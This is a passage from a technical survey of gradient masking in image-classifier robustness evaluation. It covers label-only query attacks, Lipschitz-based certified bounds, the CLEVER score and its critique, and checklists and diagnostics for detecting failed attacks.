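Some query attacks use nothing but the predicted class. HopSkipJump, for example, begins with an image that the network already misclassifies, such as a picture of something else, and moves it towards the original:

1. Search along the line between the two images, halving the interval each time, to find a point on the decision boundary.
2. Try many small random steps from that point and record which ones leave the image misclassified.
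3. Average the steps, counting those that return to the correct class as negative. The result points approximately at right angles to the boundary, into the misclassified region.
4. Step in that direction, search back towards the original image, and repeat.

Rescaling, saturating or rounding the scores does not affect a label-only attack as long as the predicted class stays the same, so the attack is a good check on layers that leave the decision boundary in place. It also gives a distance to the boundary directly. However, each query returns very little information, so the attack needs many queries. Tramèr and colleagues say that label-only attacks can match gradient attacks if run until they stop improving.

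Query attacks depend heavily on consistent answers. If a randomized network gives the wrong label 5% of the time, a ten-step binary search has a 40% chance of at least one error. Taking a majority vote at each point helps, but it requires several times as many queries. *Beware the Black-Box* left out both kinds of query attack for this reason, citing evidence that even slight input noise can stop them.

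### Masking in a kernel classifier

Yadav and colleagues used SPSA to check for masking in kernel machines, which classify an image by comparing it with the training images. Random feature classifiers approximate these machines with less computation. They pass random weighted sums of the pixels through periodic functions such as the cosine, then apply a linear classifier. The kernel determines how rapidly these functions oscillate.

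SPSA was consistently weaker than PGD against classifiers based on the Gaussian kernel, but substantially stronger against those based on the Laplacian kernel. One Laplacian classifier had seemed highly robust to gradient attacks even at very large budgets, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that such robustness figures "should not be taken at face value". They found no evidence of masking in their other models.

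Yadav and colleagues trace the problem to the Laplacian kernel's frequencies, which come from a heavy-tailed distribution, so some waves oscillate very fast. A single wave, $\cos(\omega x)$, shows why finite differences work better. Its derivative has amplitude ω, so the fastest waves dominate the gradient. Its central finite difference with step α has amplitude $|\sin(\omega\alpha)|/\alpha$, which is at most $1/\alpha$. With α = 0.01, a wave with ω = 10 contributes up to about 10 to both, while a wave with ω = 1,000 contributes up to 1,000 to the gradient but at most 100 to the finite difference. SPSA uses finite differences, so it gives more weight than the gradient does to the slow trends that persist across the perturbation budget. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully explained the masking.

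The result for the Laplacian classifiers is convincing because a successful attack is sufficient evidence on its own. The failure to find a problem in the other models is weaker evidence, because all the image attacks maximized cross-entropy and a saturated softmax would have weakened both PGD and SPSA. One model without adversarial training kept 73.4% accuracy on handwritten Japanese characters at a budget of 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. A label-only or logit-based attack would be a useful additional test of such a large claim.

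### When a query attack fails

A query attack that runs out of queries may have been close to succeeding. Square Attack overstated the robustness of two models that gradient attacks then broke: one of Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks, and Boytsov and colleagues' random ensemble of ordinary networks.

Randomness in a network can also make a query attack look more effective than it is. Tramèr and colleagues examined a randomized classifier that misclassified some unaltered test images in 5% to 10% of runs, so an attacker could defeat it by submitting the same image until it made a mistake. As with AutoAttack's stopping rule, a single mistake is weak evidence that the attack worked, so the evaluator should compare the error rates of the attack's final image and the clean image over many runs.

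When an attack fails, the evaluator can run it with the same number of queries on a control network that is known not to be robust, preferably the same architecture without the suspect layer. If the attack breaks the control but not the defended network, its failure is some evidence of robustness. If it breaks neither, the attack is too weak to test the defence. For a randomised defence, the control should have the same randomness, since noise alone may stop the attack.

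## Bounding the distance to the decision boundary from above and below

Testing an image with a fixed attack budget shows only whether the attack succeeds. The distance to the decision boundary is more informative. Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on this distance, and a limit on how fast the logits can change gives a lower bound. Gradient masking can leave the upper bound far too loose, but it cannot push a valid lower bound above the true distance.

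### Walking along the boundary

PGD starts at or near the clean image, where a masking layer may leave it no usable gradient. Some minimum-distortion attacks, like HopSkipJump, start instead from an image that the network already misclassifies. They find a point on the decision boundary, then move along the boundary toward the clean image, staying on the misclassified side. Such an attack always ends with an adversarial example, so it gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, though the bound may be loose.

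The Boundary attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), needs only predicted labels. It tries a random sideways step followed by a small step towards the clean image, and keeps the result only if the network still misclassifies it, adjusting its step lengths as it goes. On standard image tasks, the paper reports perturbations about as small as those of gradient attacks. HopSkipJump usually needs fewer queries because it estimates the boundary's direction.

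A layer that changes only the gradient has no effect on these attacks. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the margin was $x_1$ and the image was the point (3, 4). A straight line from a misclassified point at (−2, 9) to the image crosses the boundary at (0, 7), which is 4.24 from the image. Moving along the boundary to (0, 4) reduces this distance to 3. A shared divisor changes the gradient's direction but not the labels, so with the same random draws the attack follows the same path and reaches the same result.

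Gradients can speed up the walk along the boundary. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) presents attacks that use the gradient of the difference between the two logits that are tied at the boundary. This gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so the attack can use it to find the small step along the boundary that brings it closest to the clean image. Brendel and colleagues describe their attacks as more reliable under gradient masking than other gradient attacks, and as needing almost no tuning. One likely reason for the reliability is that they take the gradient at the boundary, where the softmax is not saturated and a shared divisor no longer changes the gradient's direction. Quantizers and k-WTA layers make the gradient unreliable even at the boundary, so a label-only attack is a safer choice for testing them.

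FAB can start from the clean image. It treats the boundary as flat, estimates its location from the ratio of margin to gradient, and moves there. After crossing, it pulls the result back towards the clean image and repeats the process. Multiplying the logits by a constant does not change the ratio, and FAB has no step size to set. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) attributes FAB's resistance to gradient masking to these two properties. They help against rescaling but not against a misdirected gradient, and FAB was among the attacks that mostly failed on Boytsov and colleagues' front end.

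The attack should also minimize the norm that the evaluator reports. On one MNIST network, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found adversarial examples at an average L2 distance of 1.50 with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 4.44 with iterated FGSM. Iterated FGSM controls the L∞ norm, and it did better in that norm, with a distance of 0.288 compared with 0.455 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

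Evaluations usually take the shortest distance that any run found for each test image, then report the median over all the images. If the search goes badly on a few images, the median hardly changes, but the mean can rise a lot.

### Accuracy as the budget grows

One set of distances gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD would need a separate run for each. Suppose a network misclassifies two of ten images without an attack, and the search finds distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4 for the other eight. Accuracy is then 80% at a budget of zero, at most 50% at 0.3 and 0% at 1.4.

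*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) also treats robust accuracy as a function of the perturbation budget ε. The true curve cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. If a measured curve rises, the search for adversarial examples was worse at the larger budget.

The curve must also reach zero, unless the network gives every possible image the same label. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image one label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can be at most 10%. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, including one that the network labels incorrectly for the original image's class.

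A curve that levels off well above these limits therefore proves that the attack is failing. The two-layer audio network of Dibbo and colleagues had a suspiciously flat curve. A curve that reaches zero is much weaker evidence that the attack works, because a partly masked network's curve also reaches zero eventually and may still be far too high at the small budgets that matter.

### The same images with and without the layer

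Distances vary widely between images, so comparing two networks' averages can hide the effect of a layer. A paired comparison measures each image's distance with and without the suspect layer and takes the ratio. Suppose three images have distances of 0.10, 0.40 and 1.50 without the layer and 0.12, 0.48 and 1.80 with it. The increases are small compared with the spread between images, but every ratio is 1.2.

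The comparison should include only images that both networks classify correctly, and use the same attack, starting points and number of queries for both. Removing the layer without retraining, as in the A3 ablation, prevents new weights from affecting the ratio.

Both distances are upper bounds, so a ratio above 1 may only mean that the search worked less well on the network with the layer. Testing each network's adversarial examples on the other helps detect this. Suppose the search finds a perturbation of length 0.2 without the layer and 0.9 with it. If the shorter perturbation also fools the network with the layer, both boundaries lie within 0.2 of the input, and the apparent factor of 4.5 disappears. The evaluator can also restart the search from the shorter perturbation.

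If a layer changes no labels, for example because it only rescales the logits, a label-only attack with the same random draws gives a ratio of exactly 1. If a gradient attack gives a higher median ratio for the same two networks, the excess measures how much the layer hinders that attack.

### A lower bound from the Lipschitz constant

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. If the map from pixels to logits has constant $L$ in the L2 norm, a perturbation δ can move the logit vector by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert_2$.

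To change the prediction from class $y$ to class $j$, the attacker has to reduce the gap $z_y - z_j$ to zero. This gap is the list of logits multiplied by a vector with 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the gap can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the movement of the logits:

$$\big|\Delta(z_y - z_j)\big| \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta z \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2.$$

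The smallest gap is the margin $m$, so no perturbation shorter than

$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can change the prediction. With a margin of 3 and $L$ = 10, the certified radius is 0.21. For L∞ perturbations, with $L$ measured in that norm, Brau and colleagues give the same formula with 2 in place of $\sqrt{2}$. They also point out that the radius guarantees only a stable prediction, which may be wrong.

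Multiplying the logits by β multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by β, so the radius stays the same. The earlier estimate from the margin and its local gradient is also unaffected by this scaling, but it fails when the gradient at the image is unrepresentative of the gradient elsewhere. The Lipschitz constant bounds the slope everywhere, so a flat region around the image cannot inflate the radius.

For the digit classifier with a tanh on its output, the true L∞ distance was about 0.10, but the local estimate was 19 because tanh is almost flat at a score of 4. The steepest slope of tanh is 1, so the output's Lipschitz constant in L∞ is at most the sum of the absolute weights, 39.2. The output is 0.9993 and reaches zero at the boundary, so the distance is at least 0.9993/39.2, or 0.025. This lower bound is valid, though about four times smaller than the true distance.

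A large margin indicates little about the distance to the decision boundary unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around a CIFAR-10 image, where it falls from 10.2 to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a controlled Lipschitz constant had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 around a CIFAR-10 image.

### Computing a valid constant

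The quickest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. For a layer of weights, the L2 constant is the largest singular value, the most that the layer can stretch any input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) also covers networks with branches, whose contributions add. A block with a skip connection has a constant of at most 1 plus that of the layers it skips.

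The product is tight only if every layer stretches the same direction, so it is often very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged and the true constant is 1. After ten such pairs, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1. An ordinary network may therefore have a tiny certified radius only because the bound is loose.

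Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every network. Luo and colleagues describe several compromises. SeqLip measures how well the directions stretched by one layer align with those stretched by the next. LipSDP solves a single optimization problem for the whole network, using the limits on each activation's slope. LipMIP uses integer programming to compute exact constants for ReLU networks in the L1 and L∞ norms.

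Local bounds cover only a ball around the image. Fast-Lip, for example, works out which ReLU units stay on throughout the ball, which stay off and which could switch. Only the units that could switch add uncertainty to the gradient, so the bound can be much tighter in a small ball. The resulting radius cannot exceed the radius of the ball, because the bound does not apply outside it.

### Networks designed for certification

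A 1-Lipschitz network avoids the loose product by using layers that each have a constant of at most 1. Many designs use orthogonal weight matrices, whose singular values are all 1, so the layers do not shrink the signal. Some pair them with activations that preserve length, such as sorting small groups of units or taking absolute values. Training also has to produce large margins, because a network with a valid constant can still give certificates close to zero.

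*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the leading methods for certifying L2 robustness. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, compare their own 1-Lipschitz network with earlier ones, including BRONet from 2025:

| Accuracy (%) | No perturbation | Certified at L2 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
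|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, CIFAR-10, extra generated images | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10, extra generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-100, extra generated images | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| LipNeXt, Tiny ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

On the full ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. A version trained for an L2 radius of 1 had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy.

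These radii are small compared with the usual attack budgets. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 guarantee of 36/255 covers all L∞ perturbations only up to a size of about 0.65/255, so the certified figures are not comparable with accuracy under L∞ attack at 8/255.

### Lipschitz constants by layer type

The layers discussed so far differ greatly in whether they allow such a bound. These are L2 constants for each layer on its own, without the weights around it:

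| Layer | Global Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| ReLU, tanh | 1 |
| Sigmoid with gain $g$ | $g/4$ |
| Batch normalization with stored statistics | Largest value of $\lvert\gamma\rvert/\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$ |
| Layer normalization | At most the largest $\lvert\gamma\rvert/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ |
| Divisive normalization, divisor $c + \lVert x\rVert$ shared by all units | $1/c$ |
| Soft threshold | 1 |
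| Hard threshold, quantizer, k-WTA | None |

Saturating units have a bounded slope, so their Lipschitz constant always gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. Luo and colleagues prove that the sigmoid's constant is 1/4, correcting a value of 1 in earlier literature. Raising the gain makes gradient attacks fail by pushing the gradient towards zero for most images, but it also raises the constant, which shrinks the certified distance. A gain of 1,000 gives a constant of 250.

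For normalizing layers, the Lipschitz constant depends on the offset that prevents division by zero. *ModHiFi* (2025) notes that without the offset, these layers have no global constant, because a tiny change near zero activity can reverse the output. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) gives $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$ as the most that layer normalization can stretch a change at a given input, before the learned scale γ. With zero variance and a typical offset of 10⁻⁵, this bound is 316. Ten such layers contribute a factor of 10²⁵ to the global product of layer constants, which makes the certificate useless even if real images never come near zero variance.

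Divisive normalization has the same problem when $c$ is small. From the Jacobian given earlier, the largest stretch with a shared divisor is $1/(c + \lVert x\rVert)$, which reaches $1/c$ at zero activity. With $c = 0.01$, the global constant is 100. But at an activity of length 5, the layer shrinks changes to a fifth of their size or less. A local bound can therefore use a smaller constant if activity stays away from zero throughout the region it covers.

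The offset $c$ alone does not guarantee a finite Lipschitz constant when a unit's divisor leaves out the unit's own activity. For example, if $y_1 = x_1/(c + |x_2|)$, the slope with respect to $x_2$ near $x_2 = 0$ has size $x_1/c^2$, which grows without limit as $x_1$ grows. The layer then has a finite constant only if something else limits $x_1$, such as the finite range of the pixels. Models of inhibition from neighbouring neurons can have this form, so a designer should check which units the divisor includes.

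The table's figure for batch normalization applies only when the layer uses stored statistics. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) notes that an argument about one image at a time does not cover a layer that uses batch statistics.

The convolutional normalization of Liu and colleagues can directly tighten the bound given by the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. It sets all the singular values of each output channel's weights to 1. Together, the channels can still stretch the input by up to the square root of the number of channels, so a layer with 64 channels has a Lipschitz constant of at most 8. A learned filter applied after the normalization can raise this limit.

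A k-WTA layer has no Lipschitz constant because it is discontinuous. In the earlier example, swapping two units changed the margin by about 4. If their activities differ by a millionth, a change of about a millionth is enough to cause the swap, so the ratio of output change to input change is in the millions, and it grows without limit as the activities get closer.

Even so, a lower bound on distance is possible for particular images, as with the active-set certificate for sparse coding. The winners cannot change until the weakest winner and the strongest loser have equal activities. If their activities differ by $g$, making them equal takes an L2 change of at least $g/\sqrt{2}$ at the layer's input. In the example, $g$ was 0.01, so the minimum change is about 0.007. While the winners stay the same, the layer is linear and the usual bound applies. But a wide k-WTA layer is meant to change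 winners after very small perturbations, so most of these certificates would be tiny.

### When a bound is only an estimate

The radius formula divides by $L$, so underestimating $L$ makes the radius too large. Power iteration, the standard way to find a matrix's largest singular value, approaches that value from below. If it stops at 1.8 in each of ten layers where the true value is 2, the product $L$ is too small by a factor of 2.9, and the radius is too large by the same factor. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the value from above.

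Software errors can also invalidate a proof. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one published certifier that found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, it certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, although many of those digits had adversarial examples within that radius. They also warn that when a model is trained in reduced precision, as LipNeXt is, whether the constant is valid depends on the arithmetic throughout.

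Estimating the Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients is riskier still. Suppose a classifier takes one input between 0 and 1, rounds it up to the nearest 1/255, and subtracts 0.5 to get its score. At an input of 0.6 the score is 0.1, and lowering the input by about 0.1 reaches the boundary. But the score is flat everywhere except at the jumps between rounded values. A random point almost never lands on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero, which makes the estimated constant zero and the estimated radius infinite.

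### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues built a robustness score on sampled gradients in 2018 and called it CLEVER. They wanted a measure that did not depend on the strength of any particular attack. For an image $x_0$ with predicted class $c$ and rival class $j$, they take the gap $g = z_c - z_j$. Its local Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm within a ball around the image. If that constant were known exactly, the gap divided by it would be a true lower bound, up to the radius of the ball. CLEVER estimates it as follows:

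1. Draw 1,024 random points in a ball of radius 5 around the image, compute the norm of the gradient of $g$ at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of the constant.
4. Divide $g(x_0)$ by the estimate and cap the result at 5.

The third step relies on extreme value theory, under which the maximum of many random draws, suitably rescaled, can approach only one of three families of distributions. Of these, only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper limit, which a bounded gradient requires. The fit is supposed to give the largest possible gradient even if no sample reached it. The untargeted score is the smallest result from running the procedure on every other class.

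Weng and colleagues tested eleven networks, and the reverse Weibull distribution fitted the maxima well for nearly every image. In most cases the scores were smaller than the distances attacks found, as a lower bound should be. The scores mostly rose for networks defended with distillation or a bounded ReLU, which levels off above a set value. Weng and colleagues took the increase as confirmation that the defences worked.

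Some of their own averages contradict the claim to estimate a lower bound. The table compares L2 distances under Carlini and Wagner's attack with CLEVER scores for the same images and target classes:

| Network | Least likely class: attack | CLEVER | Runner-up class: attack | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.377 | 1.257 | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| MNIST, distilled | 2.644 | 1.532 | 1.542 | 1.330 |
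| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 2.349 | 3.312 | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 1.123 | 0.620 | 0.262 | 0.599 |

A lower bound cannot exceed the distance to any adversarial example. With the bounded ReLU, the average CLEVER score is above the average attack distance for both targets. The attack distances are slightly shorter than for the undefended convolutional network, while the least-likely-class score is more than twice as high. A bounded ReLU has zero slope above its limit, so masking is a plausible cause. But masking cannot fully explain CLEVER's errors, because the CIFAR-10 network in the last row has no such defence and its runner-up score is more than double the attack distance.

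The sampling may be part of the problem. In 784 dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface, so more than 99.9% of uniformly drawn points around an MNIST digit are at least 4.95 away from it. The adversarial examples in the table are much closer. CLEVER therefore measures gradients mostly on very noisy digits, and a good fit to those gradients cannot reveal a steep region that contains none of the samples.

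### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that CLEVER shares the main weakness of attacks. He wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample places a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. With 255 steps, the staircase only rounds the pixels to 8-bit precision, so the network works much as before. But the sampled gradients are all zero, so CLEVER rates the network as highly robust.

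CLEVER applies only to functions that have a Lipschitz constant, and a staircase function has none. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz. As the ramps get narrower, the chance that a sample lands on one falls towards zero, while the true Lipschitz constant grows. Each sample of an image contains thousands of pixels, and a single pixel on a ramp gives a large gradient, so with 512,000 samples of a CIFAR-10 image, the ramps would have to fill less than about a billionth of the pixel range for CLEVER to be likely to miss them all. The argument holds in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers are too coarse for ramps that narrow.

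In practice, the computer's rounding is the bigger danger, as Goodfellow also argued. A sigmoid can saturate until its gradient rounds to zero, as Brendel and Bethge had found, and CLEVER then computes its score as if the function were flat. Because CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, a user cannot tell whether a good score means that the network is robust or that the estimate has failed.

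Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* with three main points. CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax cannot affect it. It samples many points around the image, so some are likely to fall outside a small region of masked gradients. CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network works, so they can use BPDA for layers without a useful derivative.

They tested the last point on a 121-layer network for ImageNet, with 100 images and two transformations that mask gradients. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other was JPEG compression. In the backward pass they treated both as the identity:

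| Average L2 CLEVER score | Runner-up class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| 3-bit colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The scores fell by 19% to 28%, so neither transformation appeared to add robustness when measured by CLEVER with BPDA. This solves the problem in the staircase example, provided the evaluator knows that the staircase is there.

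The other two replies are weaker. Using logits avoids a saturated softmax, but the hidden units in Brendel and Bethge's sigmoid network had saturated, and their zero derivatives also affect the gradients of the logits. Random sampling helps if masking is confined to a small area around the image, but not with a staircase, which is flat almost everywhere, or with units that stay saturated throughout the ball. Weng and colleagues also argued that numerical problems mainly affect attackers who estimate gradients from outputs, but they made an exception for cases where backpropagation fails, as it does with saturated units. The complaint about silent failure therefore still holds. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user knew about the masking and removed it.

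The same paper introduced a second-order score that also uses the curvature of the logit gap. If $b$ is the gradient norm at the image and $a$ is the largest curvature in the ball, the gap at distance $d$ is at least $g(x_0) - bd - ad^2/2$, and the radius is the distance at which this expression reaches zero. With exact values, the radius is a valid lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, but CLEVER estimates $a$ by sampling too. In a flat, saturated region, both $a$ and $b$ are close to zero, and the score again reaches its cap.

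BPDA also changes what the score measures, because it treats a quantizer as the identity and ignores that rounding can amplify a change. The 3-bit reduction maps a pixel value of 31 out of 255 to 0 but leaves a value of 32 unchanged, so a change of one level at the input becomes a change of 32 levels inside the network. A valid lower bound has to allow for this amplification in every pixel that an attacker could push across a threshold. CLEVER with BPDA does not, so its score would not be a guaranteed lower bound even if the sampling always found the largest gradient.

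## Combining the tests into a verdict

Any single diagnostic can miss masked gradients, so an evaluator has to combine several. Many researchers have instead relied on a short list of warning signs that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018.

### Five warning signs

1. *One-step attacks beat iterative ones.* An iterative attack searches the same region more thoroughly, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
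2. *Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.* Full knowledge of the network should never be a handicap, so if an outsider does better, the gradient isn't helping.
3. *Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success.* With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so any failure is a failure of the search.
4. *Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.* Trying 100,000 random points within the budget should be much less effective than following a useful gradient.
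5. *A larger budget does not increase success.* It includes every perturbation that a smaller budget allows, so success should rise.

Any of these signs is a good reason to distrust an attack, but their absence is only weak evidence that the attack is reliable. Suppose a network's true robust accuracy is 30%, but its accuracy under a partly masked PGD attack is 60%. Accuracy might be 70% under FGSM and 65% under a query attack, while random sampling finds no adversarial examples. Doubling the perturbation budget might lower accuracy under PGD to 40%, and removing the budget might lower it to zero. None of the five signs appears, yet PGD overstates robust accuracy by 30 percentage points.

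In tests by Gomes, a defence called Feature Scatter kept 67.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. FGSM did less damage than PGD, a larger budget did more, and unbounded PGD lowered accuracy to zero, as expected when gradients aren't masked. The only warning sign was a query attack that lowered accuracy half a point further than PGD. AutoAttack lowered it to 39%.

### A defence that passes all five

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of signs of gradient masking might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that nevertheless used the list to decide whether a defence masks gradients. Its counterexample is parametric noise injection, a defence whose designers had reported none of the signs.

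Parametric noise injection replaces each weight or activation $v_i$ with $v_i + \alpha_i \eta$, where η is random noise scaled to the spread of the values in that layer. The network learns the coefficients $\alpha_i$ during adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them at 4/255, with ten steps of PGD and five restarts. For the last column, they averaged 25 gradients at each step:

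| Accuracy (%) | No attack | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 78.12 | 50.94 | not needed |
| Noise in the weights, one coefficient per layer | 82.02 | 60.60 | 44.50 |
| Noise in the weights, one coefficient per weight | 79.76 | 63.40 | 48.00 |
| Noise in the activations, one coefficient per layer | 82.08 | 55.12 | 42.64 |

The noise seemed to raise robustness by as much as 12 points, but all three noisy networks did worse than the baseline once the attack averaged its gradients. The same happened with every other variant tested, including versions of a vision transformer.

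The noise may also have weakened adversarial training. If the noise disrupted the attack that generated the training examples, the network trained on easier perturbations, much as k-WTA networks did. The higher clean accuracy fits this explanation, since adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist but note that even the longer list may miss some cases.

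### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct way to check an attack is to give it a network that certainly has an adversarial example within the budget. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a network separately for each test image:

1. Sample random points well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its limit.
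2. Run all the points through the defended network, up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner points from the outer ones without error. If this is impossible, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new two-class network, starting from the clean image.

Every outer point is now an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The control is a random search with about as many samples as the attack uses. If the random search also succeeds, the planted examples are too easy to find, and the attack's success is only weak evidence of its strength.

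The test suits suspect layers well because it keeps every layer except the last, along with any masking those layers cause. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer's weights to match the original range of logits. Otherwise, the new network might lose the large logits that saturated the original softmax, and a weak attack would pass the test.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two. The stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the test. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable evaluation, because the new last layer creates a new decision boundary, which may be easier to reach than the original one.

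### Monitoring the search

Pintor and colleagues look for faults while the attack runs. Their six indicators each come with a remedy:

| Indicator | Trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes sharply very close to the image | Averaging over noise |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned another image | Keep the best image found |
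| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the model used to make it, but not the target | A substitute that includes the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a perturbation limit | A different loss |

"Indicators of Attack Failure" checks its first two indicators on a small sample before running the full attack, and the next three on the attack's results. If the attack still fails and no indicator has triggered, the last step is to rerun it with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The paper warns that a stronger attack might succeed even when none of the indicators triggers. The first indicator only detects gradients that are zero or missing, so it misses a gradient of 10⁻²⁰ that consists of rounding errors.

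Gomes instead proposes continuous scores, which could rank networks by how much they mask gradients. One is the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations. Another, collinearity, is the average cosine between the perturbations at successive PGD steps. Low values mean the gradient at the image poorly predicts where the attack ends up. A third score is the length of the loss gradient, which Gomes expects to be larger in masked networks.

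| CIFAR-10 network | FGSM–PGD cosine at 8/255 | PGD collinearity | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.068 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM, at 16/255 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.742 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.022 |
| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.021 |
| Adversarial training with PGD, at 8/255 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.020 |

The first two scores separate the masked defences from the PGD-trained network. But the ordinary network scores as badly as the worst masked one, even though it isn't masked, since PGD fools it on every image. A low score therefore indicates a curved loss surface rather than masking. Gomes recommends comparing each network with a robust one of the same architecture.

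Gradient length hardly distinguishes the last three networks, and it leads to the wrong verdict for saturating layers because saturation shrinks the gradient. The cosine scores can fail too. If a layer turns the gradient in the same wrong direction throughout the perturbation budget, FGSM and PGD will give similar results and both scores will be high.

### Comparing gradients with finite differences

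Some defenders check their gradients against finite differences. They move the image a small distance η in each direction along a unit vector $v$ and compare

$$v^\top \nabla_x L \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{L(x + \eta v) - L(x - \eta v)}{2\eta}.$$

If the backpropagated slope matches the finite-difference estimate, backpropagation is computing the correct slope at the scale of the finite-difference step. This rules out programming errors and some numerical faults, but the correct slope can still be useless to an attacker. In a saturated network both values may be zero, and on a k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) plateau they agree until the set of winning units changes.

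The earlier layer that replaced a pixel value $x$ with $x - 0.002\sin(1000x)$ is another example. At $x = 0$ its derivative is −1, and so is a finite difference with η = 0.00001. With η = 8/255, the finite difference is about +1, which is the slope that matters to an attacker with that budget. The comparison should therefore include steps as large as the budget. It should also use the attack's direction, because the slope in a random direction is close to zero in a large image.

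Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, used this check to argue that their defence does not mask gradients. DRIFT puts four small learned filters in front of a frozen ImageNet classifier and picks one at random for each prediction. Training makes the gradients through different filters nearly perpendicular, so that a perturbation made for one filter has little effect on the others.

Guesmi and Shafique checked the gradient against finite differences in ten random directions per image, with steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. They describe the median mismatch, between 0.005 and 0.008, as small. However, the median gradient length was 1.67 and the images have 150,528 colour values, so the typical slope in a random direction is only about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. The mismatch is at least as large as the slope being checked, so a gradient of zero would have given a similar result.

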